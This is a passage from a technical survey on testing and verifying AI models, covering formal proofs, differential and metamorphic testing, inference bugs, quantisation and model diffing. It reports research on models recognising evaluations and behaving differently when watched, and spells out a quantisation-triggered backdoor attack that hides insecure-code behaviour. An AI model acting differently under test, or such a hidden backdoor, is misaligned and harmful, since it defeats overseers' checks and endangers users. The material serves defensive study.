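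The strongest argument for this approach is that testing can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and a very capable AI system may create such situations. *Provably Safe AI* also argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most common objection is about the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he writes, it would be very difficult to measure starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

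Dalrymple and colleagues require a model to have only as much detail as the specification calls for, and where something is uncertain, the model can allow for more possibilities than really exist. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might have brakes that slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so it lies between 25 and 50 metres. A controller that always leaves 50 metres is safe for every value in the range, and the engineer can prove this without a theory of tyre friction. On ice, though, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second each second and need 100 metres, so it would crash even though the proof was still valid.

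So the objection isn't fatal for a system with a few measurable quantities and known limits. In the 2026 competition, one set of 80 problems tested whether verifiers could determine if a small network keeps a simulated drone stable. The top two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. However, the model of the drone's motion is itself a neural network trained to approximate the physics, and the proofs don't establish how closely it matches a real drone.

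Biology is much harder. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says that one kind of proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It would involve quantum chemistry, and scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. He or she thinks developers who built only verified software instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors.

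Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provable safety, replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, which makes strong guarantees more valuable. He also expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics in that time, which should make the guarantees easier to produce.

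AI has since become far better at writing proofs, as the compiler projects show. That supports Omohundro's point about cost, but it doesn't resolve Dickson's objection, because engineers can't use a better prover to find out whether their range of braking forces includes the forces possible on ice.

### How the UK's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, initially led by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposals before anyone carries them out.

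ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected, so the agency cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first priority is cybersecurity.

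One reason for that choice, according to ARIA (2025), is that AI may change society sooner than expected, and researchers get feedback much faster in information technology than in other fields. Verified software also has a record of success. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even in a helicopter with people on board.

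The new focus largely avoids the two main difficulties with neural networks, because a program has a precise meaning in its programming language and engineers can often say exactly what it should do. But the proofs will mostly be about software that AI writes, so they won't show how the AI itself behaves.

The programme still plans to work on physical systems such as energy grids, where a neural network might act as the controller. Ammann describes a design with three parts: a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a simpler backup controller that can take over. Engineers would prove that the combination is safe. If the monitor always switches to the backup in time, the proof can rely mostly on those two parts, and the main controller can be a network that nobody knows how to verify. The engineers would still need a specification for the grid and a model of how it behaves. The revised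 programme also funds research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

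## Can comparison testing find faults in trained models?

A verifier needs a property to prove, and for most models nobody has written one. Differential testing needs only a second model for the same task, and metamorphic testing needs only a change to the input whose effect on the right answer is known.

### Searching for inputs that divide networks

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to neural networks. They tested three networks for each of five tasks, which included classifying photos, steering a car from camera images and detecting malware. Good networks agree on most ordinary inputs, so the team searched for inputs on which they don't:

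1. Start with an input that all three networks label the same way, such as a photo of a red car.
2. Pick one network and calculate which small change to the photo would make it less confident of "car" while keeping the other two confident.
3. Make that change, but only in realistic ways, for example by darkening the whole photo or adding specks like dirt on a lens.
4. Repeat until one network gives a different label.

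Step 2 relies on gradients, which measure how much each output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly. Ordinary programs rarely have useful gradients, because small input changes often have no effect until one makes the program take a different branch.

The search also tries to activate neurons (the units in a network's layers) that earlier tests left inactive. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the share of neurons activated instead of code coverage, which reveals almost nothing about a network. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of the networks' code, but they strongly activated at most a third of the neurons.

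The search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 starting inputs. On average, each took no more than a second to find on a laptop. One driving network steered left on a photo of a road but right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Many of the disagreements may have the same cause, so the totals don't show how many separate faults the networks had.

The team could label the new inputs automatically by taking the majority's answer as correct. That fails if most of the networks make the same mistake, and if they all make it, comparison misses it because the networks don't disagree. Pei and colleagues thought such shared mistakes were unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently.

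### When language models disagree

Two language models can both answer a question well in different words, so testers usually compare something simpler, such as the label each model chooses or whether its code works. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration project that used a language model for translation. The engineers tried a second model to save money, and its disagreement with the original model on one item led them to their first wrongly accepted translation.

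Disagreement can also expose faults in the rules that models are supposed to follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published principles for their behaviour. When the models' responses to a scenario differed widely, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to break the principles. In many of these scenarios two principles conflicted, so a model could hardly satisfy both. LLVM's developers had a similar problem when two optimisations relied on contradictory rules about poison.

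Comparing models from different companies helps. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models labeled passages of text, and the labels varied much more between companies than within one. With three models from three companies, the majority's label was less accurate when the models disagreed more, so disagreement was useful for choosing which cases experts should check.

But a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, or even that either is. Csmith's designers took great care to generate only programs with a single correct result, which nobody can do for ordinary language. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how often 13 models agreed with a person who had labelled the same texts. In the more reliable datasets, agreement was about 0.89 on texts that two other people had labelled the same way, and 0.66 on texts they had labelled differently.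 Much of the disagreement therefore came from unclear texts or instructions.

The test can also be at fault. *Doc2CI* (2026) examines 86 cases in which some models scored well and others badly at writing the same configuration file. In 68, the difference came from the benchmark or from how complete the files were. Only the other 18 involved a file that was actually broken.

### Checking a chess engine that no human can beat

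Metamorphic testing needs only one model. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied it to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. No grandmaster can say whether a difficult position should be rated 0.3 or 0.4. But even a beginner can see that the rating should stay the same if White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes to the other player, because it is still the same game.

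If Leela rates a position 0.3 and its mirror image −0.4, at least one rating is off by 0.35 or more, because the two positions have the same true value and the ratings are 0.7 apart. The tester doesn't need to know that value, so the method still works when the model is better than every human judge.

Fluri and colleagues also checked positions with only one legal move. Because the move is forced, the rating should be the same before and after it. The rating should also stay about the same after Leela's own recommended move. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating, because the remaining rules don't depend on direction.

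| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

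The first row looks worse partly because the researchers tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference.

Large failures were rare, but some would have lost games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations made failures only about three to seven times rarer. The researchers also looked for large failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions with the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

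### Forecasts that can't all be right

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, but a tester can compare it with other forecasts immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts Donald Trump's chance of winning an election at 50% and the chance of somebody else winning at 70%. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 120%.

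Whatever Trump's true chance was, at least one forecast is wrong by 10 points or more. If it was 30%, the second forecast is right and the first is 20 points too high. If it was 50%, the first is right and the second is 20 points too high. If it was 40%, both are 10 points too high.

A trader could profit from the mistake by selling two tickets at these prices, 50 and 70 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1 whoever wins, so the profit is always 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues use a refined version of this guaranteed profit to measure ten kinds of inconsistency on one scale.

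Fluri and colleagues had tested two OpenAI models on four kinds of check. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years never move in an impossible direction, such as a slower world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
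| The chances of two events, and of each given the other, satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of these failures. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Newer models are better, but some are still inconsistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on questions that depend on a hidden fact. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also estimates that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. These answers imply that the report has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

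On questions like these, the direct and implied answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were about three times as large for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM's gaps mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's gaps remained in every wording.

Within each model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers tended to go with less accurate answers, so a gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, the direct one was usually further from the truth. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the implied one was worse on average.

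### Consistent but wrong

A model can pass every consistency check and still be useless. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that has to give the probability of each of three possible labels. If it always gives a 1/3 probability that a label is right and a 2/3 probability that it is wrong, its answers are consistent but don't help identify the correct label.

So developers can't make a forecaster accurate just by making it consistent. Paleka and colleagues built one that adjusted its forecasts to satisfy certain checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

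Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with forecasts from GPT-5.1. Forecasting systems commonly make mistakes like giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The researchers trained a second model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This reduced the measured inconsistency by 82–90% and the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but increased the error by 4%.

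Unlike the rules of probability, most rules about language have exceptions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 550,000 tests based on 36 such rules on GPT-4 and two other models, which failed 18% of them. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in that study, reports that the team checked 937 failures by hand. Between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task. For example, replacing a word with a synonym can change what a sentence means, in which case a different answer may be correct.

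### Do models make the same mistakes?

Differential testing works best if models fail independently. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model fails on a tenth of the questions the first gets wrong. The comparison is much less useful if it fails on half of them:

| | Independent errors | Second model fails on half of the first's errors |
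|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

A tester who accepts only agreed answers reduces the error rate from 10% to 1.2% if the models' errors are independent. With the overlapping errors, the rate falls only to 5.6%, and the comparison misses half of the first model's mistakes.

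If a question has more than two possible answers, the models can also be wrong in different ways, which a comparison would reveal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this fails to happen. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
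|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But neither problem readily explains why models from the same company, or built on the same design, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

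*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. In the example above, both models are right or both are wrong on 82% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 90% if half of the errors overlap. The overlap therefore accounts for 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance agreement and full agreement, or 0.44 on a scale where 0 means independent. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

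Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another's answers, because the grader accepts any mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

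These results undermine the assumption behind *DeepXplore*, at least for language models, and resemble what Knight and Leveson found with human programmers. Models still disagree often enough for comparisons to be useful. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge and reasoning test. Their errors could still be correlated, since two models with independent errors that were each right 80% of the time would disagree on at least 32% of questions.

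### From a failing prompt to a repair

A tester can shorten a failing prompt in much the same way they would shorten a program that a compiler gets wrong. But deleting a sentence may change the right answer, much as deleting code can introduce undefined behaviour. A model's output can also vary between runs, so the tester has to run each shortened prompt several times.

Even a very short prompt that triggers a failure rarely leads to a repair. With a compiler, a few lines of code can point a developer to a single faulty condition, such as one in LLVM that treated −3 as an unsigned number. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data that the tester has never seen. Developers can filter the output, change the instructions or train the model further, but none of these corrects an identifiable faulty part,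 and further training can change answers to unrelated questions.

Sometimes a failure helps engineers find faulty training data instead. Pei and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled handwritten digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and looked for the most similar images in the training data. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The task was easier than usual, though, because they had a network trained on correct labels for comparison and already knew which two digits were involved.

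### Models that recognise a test

Compilers normally treat a test program like any other, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model several questions about where each record came from. Across pairs of one test record and one real-use record, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models from the same company, the newest did best.

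This measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Some evidence on that comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend from one model to the other. A low figure wouldn't be reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

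Developers and evaluators now take this into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and says readers should also consider the evidence of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

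A model's ability to recognise a test is probably less of a problem for forecasts, since a tester can ask two related questions in separate conversations and each looks like an ordinary request. It is a bigger problem when testing whether a model follows rules when it thinks nobody is checking. Comparing several models doesn't help if they all recognise the test and behave well.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test directly whether it behaves differently when it is being evaluated. They find patterns of activity associated with evaluation awareness, strengthen or suppress them, and run the same task again. This is a metamorphic test, because a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested should get the same result in both runs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing these patterns altered behaviour relevant to safety.

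## Can a changed model be checked against the version it replaces?

When one model is a modified copy of another, the old version can serve as the specification, as the unoptimised program does in translation validation. With two unrelated models, a tester has no such reference and can't assume that either is right when they disagree. How closely the new version should match the old one depends on the change. Moving the same weights to new software or hardware should make almost no difference. Compressing the weights alters nearly every number slightly. Further training is supposed to change some answers.

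### Same weights, worse answers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers had got worse. The company's report, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traces this to three faults, none of which involved a change to the weights:

| Fault | Began | Effect |
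|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPUs | 25 August | Occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | Sometimes dropped the most likely next token |

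The compiler bug affected the last step in producing each token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random from the most likely ones. Finding those requires sorting a long list spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes a common version, which splits the list into groups, takes the largest number from each, and sorts only those.

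Suppose the list is 9, 8, 3, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4 and the software has to find the top three. The shortcut splits the list into pairs and keeps the larger number from each, which leaves 9, 3, 7 and 5, so it returns 9, 7 and 5. It misses the 8, which was paired with the 9. It can't miss the 9, because the largest number in the list is also the largest in its group. Used properly, the shortcut should therefore never lose the most likely token.

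Anthropic had already seen the most likely token disappear in December 2024. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, XLA, was allowed to do some of the steps with 32-bit numbers because the chip handles those faster. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes didn't. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, and another selects tokens with at least that probability, but uses values rounded to three digits. The most likely token now has a probability of 0.401, so it isn't selected.

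The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround. It had also been hiding a separate bug that made the compiled approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and some models.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

McAllister writes that the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Comparing the probabilities that the old and new software give for the same prompts is far more sensitive, because it reveals a dropped token even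 when the final answer is still good.

Users noticed the problems first, but their reports were inconsistent because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reduced it to a short program, which Anthropic shared with the XLA team. The program gave the right result on an ordinary processor, so the clearest evidence of the bug came from what was in effect differential testing.

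Anthropic first saw the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that matched the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. The company then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was slightly slower. It also began running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, because a test on a separate server could not have exposed the routing error.

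Comparing the model's outputs isn't enough if the fault is in the program around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another round of complaints to three changes in its products. Direct access to the models was unaffected. One change was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

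### The same question, 80 answers

The strictest check on new software is to require exactly the same output as the old software. But even the old software may give different outputs for the same input. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

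Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the operations a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave bit-for-bit identical results. The order in which cores finish is therefore not the main reason that language models give varying answers, although many engineers thought it was.

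The usual cause is batch size. When a server has many requests, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. When there are few, this would leave cores idle, so several cores split one long sum and then combine their subtotals. That changes the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to always choose the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". A tiny difference in rounding had changed which token ranked as most likely, and that changed the text that followed.

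The team then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used program for running models adopted the same approach.

Exact agreement can matter during training too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, often runs the same weights in two programs, one to write the answers quickly and the other to calculate the updates. In Thinking Machines' experiment, training collapsed partway through unless the team corrected for small differences between the two programs' results. Training went smoothly without the correction when the results were identical.

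Repeatable output lets engineers attribute any new difference to the change they made. But two types of chip can still give different results, because each may add numbers in a different order. When engineers move a model to new hardware, they have to decide how much difference to allow.

### Checking the compilers that run models

XLA and similar compilers turn a network's array operations into code for a particular chip. Testers can fuzz them much as they fuzz C compilers. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and his colleagues described NNSmith, which generates random networks, compiles them and compares their outputs with those of a reference implementation. NNSmith uses a solver to make the array sizes fit together and a search to find inputs that don't produce infinities or NaNs, which would make the comparison meaningless. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour for the same reason. NNSmith found 72 new bugs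 in four systems, including PyTorch and Nvidia's TensorRT.

Because of rounding, such a test has to accept small differences, and a generous tolerance can hide real faults, as KernelBench's could.

Researchers have also proved some of XLA's optimisations correct. TensorRight, a tool from 2025, checks the rules by which XLA replaces one group of array operations with another. A simple rule of this kind is that reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged. TensorRight proved 115 of 175 such rules for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. But these proofs don't cover rounding or the final code XLA generates for the chip, so they probably would not have caught Anthropic's top-k bug.

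Engineers can also test one whole training system against another. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model from scratch with Google's software on TPUs, whereas the original developers had used PyTorch on GPUs. Small rounding differences build up over a long training run, so nobody would expect the two sets of weights to match. The team instead compared the models' progress during training and their performance on data held out from training, and reports that the models matched on both.

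### How far can a compressed model drift?

Developers often compress a model so that it needs less memory and runs faster. They may prune it by removing weights or whole neurons, or quantise it by storing its numbers with fewer bits. To quantise a weight, the software divides it by a fixed scale and rounds to a whole number, then multiplies by the scale when it needs the value. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.47 is stored as 5 and used as 0.5. Four bits can hold only the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so a weight of 0.93, which would round to 9, is stored as 7 and used as 0.7.

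The compressed model's scores will almost always differ a little from the original's, so it is more useful to check whether the difference changes the chosen token than to require exact equality.

Suppose no token's score moves by more than e. The leading token's score can drop by at most e and the runner-up's can rise by at most e, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2e. If the gap was larger than that, the same token still leads. With e = 0.1, a token that scores 5.0 stays ahead of one that scores 4.6 but might fall behind one that scores 4.9.

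A similar limit applies when the software picks tokens at random. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so no probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(2e). For e = 0.1, the factor is about 1.22.

Both limits apply to one token at a time, when both models are given the same preceding text. Once one token differs, the models are continuing different texts, as in the example of Feynman's birthplace.

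### Proving that two networks stay close

A developer can measure how much the scores change on sample prompts, but a guarantee requires a limit that holds for every input. Finding the range of each network's output separately and subtracting one range from the other usually gives a limit too loose to be useful. By this method, two identical networks with outputs between 0 and 1 could differ by as much as 1.

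*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a better method, which tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. For example, a network might multiply its input a, between 0 and 1, first by 0.47 and then by 0.62. Quantisation rounds these weights to 0.5 and 0.6.

1. After the first multiplication, the new value minus the old one is 0.5a − 0.47a = 0.03a, so the difference is between 0 and 0.03.
2. A ReLU can't increase the size of a difference, so adding one here would do no harm.
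3. The second multiplication scales the existing difference by the new weight, 0.6, which gives 0 to 0.018. The change in the weight, −0.02, also multiplies the old value, which is between 0 and 0.47. This adds between −0.0094 and 0.

The final difference is therefore between −0.0094 and 0.018. Analysing the networks separately would give a range from about −0.29 to 0.3. The real difference is 0.0086a, so even the narrower range is somewhat wider than necessary, and the excess grows in networks with many layers.

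Paulsen (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, tightened the bounds for ReLUs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combined the idea with a more efficient way to represent ranges, in a tool called VeryDiff. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that later won the 2026 competition, on pairs of original and pruned networks:

| Networks | What the tool had to prove | VeryDiff's proofs | α,β-CROWN's proofs |
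|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs stay within a set distance | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs stay within a set distance | 352 | 175 |
| Particle collisions at CERN | Same label wherever the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, with 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

The last row uses a weaker requirement than giving the same label on every input, which pruned models rarely do. Pruning nearly always shifts the boundary where two labels' scores tie, at least slightly, and this changes the label of any input the boundary moves across. Following the difference also made VeryDiff slower at checking that all labels match.

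Teuber and colleagues therefore required agreement only where the original network is confident. If it gives a label a probability of at least 90%, that label's score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. By the 2e rule, the pruned network must choose the same label if no score moves by more than 1.09. The guarantee excludes inputs on which the original is less confident, and for some networks the tool succeeded only at a confidence threshold of 99.99999%, which covers very few inputs. The guarantee also relies on the original being right when it is confident.

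Quantisation is harder to analyse than pruning because rounding makes values jump in steps. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) encloses each step function between two parallel lines, as verifiers do with a ReLU, and treats rounding and clipping as one operation. Its more precise method gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower on average than an earlier tool's, but only when inputs could vary very little. For larger ranges, the earlier tool's bounds were tighter. The paper's simpler method ran almost 300 times as fast.

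Another way to save work is to reuse the proof about the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that parts of such a proof often remain valid after quantisation because mostly the same ReLUs stay active. It reports more disruption after pruning. The method was still slow.

Debbas and colleagues' main results are for the tiny aircraft networks, so developers who compress language models still rely on testing.

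### What quantisation does to language models

Developers usually judge a quantised language model by its average score on standard tests. In 2024, Abhinav Dutta and his colleagues at Microsoft Research found that even when this average hardly moved, many individual answers had changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and quantisation spoils 50 of those answers and corrects 50 others, its score is still 70%, but a tenth of its answers have changed. The model is now worse for anyone who relied on one of the 50 spoiled answers. The researchers recommend counting these changes and measuring how much the token probabilities have changed.

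Someone can also exploit the rounding on purpose. Kazuki Egashira and his colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated an attack in 2024 that works like this:

1. Train a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. Work out the range within which each weight can vary without changing its quantised value. With a scale of 0.1, anything between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5.
3. Train the model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range.

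The attacker publishes the result, which passes ordinary tests. A user who quantises it gets back the model from step 1. No weight has moved by more than half the scale, but the attacker has chosen all the movements to work together. Testing the full-precision model can't reveal this, so users have to test the quantised version.

### Finding out what training changed

If a developer trains a model further, its answers are supposed to change, so neither equality nor a small e is the right requirement. Comparing the new version with the old one, which is called model diffing, can still help to show what else changed.

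The simplest check is to give both versions the same prompts, collect the answers that differ, and look for a pattern, often with the help of another language model. Since a single model can give 80 different answers to one question, testers also need to compare the old version with itself to see how much variation is normal. Some patterns will still appear by chance. If testers consider 200 possible patterns and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about ten false alarms, so they have to check any promising pattern on new prompts.

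Researchers can also compare what happens inside the models. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns a single set of features from the internal activity of both versions. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a question about the user's private life. The crosscoder describes each feature with one list of numbers for the old model and another for the new one. If the old model's numbers are all close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

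In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and their colleagues found that many of these apparently new features were false positives. They compared the basic version of Google's small Gemma 2 model with the version trained for chat. The crosscoder's training penalised large numbers, so if a concept was present but weak in the basic model, the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by setting the concept's numbers for that model to zero. The concept then looked as if chat training had created it. In other cases, the crosscoder used different features for the same concept in the two models. A different training rule produced far fewer false positives. The remaining features included ones for false information and for several reasons to refuse a request.

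A stronger test of a feature is to change it and see what the model does. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 with GPT-4o, after they had trained it to give wrong advice on narrow subjects and it had begun to behave badly on unrelated ones too. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and found several that had become more active, including one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening that feature in the original model caused similar misbehaviour, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced the problem. This is good evidence that the feature was a cause of the misbehaviour.

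Minder and his colleagues also found a much simpler method for models trained on one narrow topic. They gave both versions unrelated text and subtracted the old model's internal activity from the new model's over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the new model's activity as it wrote, it produced text much like the data it had been trained on. But mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the signal, so the method may work less well on models that developers train for real use.

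In 2026 Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken adapted crosscoders to compare models with different designs. They reserved some features for one model only, so that not every feature had to be shared. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, though they had not specified either in advance. Developers could use this method when a new model has a different design from the one it replaces.

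These methods can find differences, but none can prove that no others exist. Comparing outputs covers only the prompts that testers try. A crosscoder reproduces the models' internal activity only approximately, so it can miss a change in the part it leaves out. It can also miss a change that appears only on text the researchers did not use.

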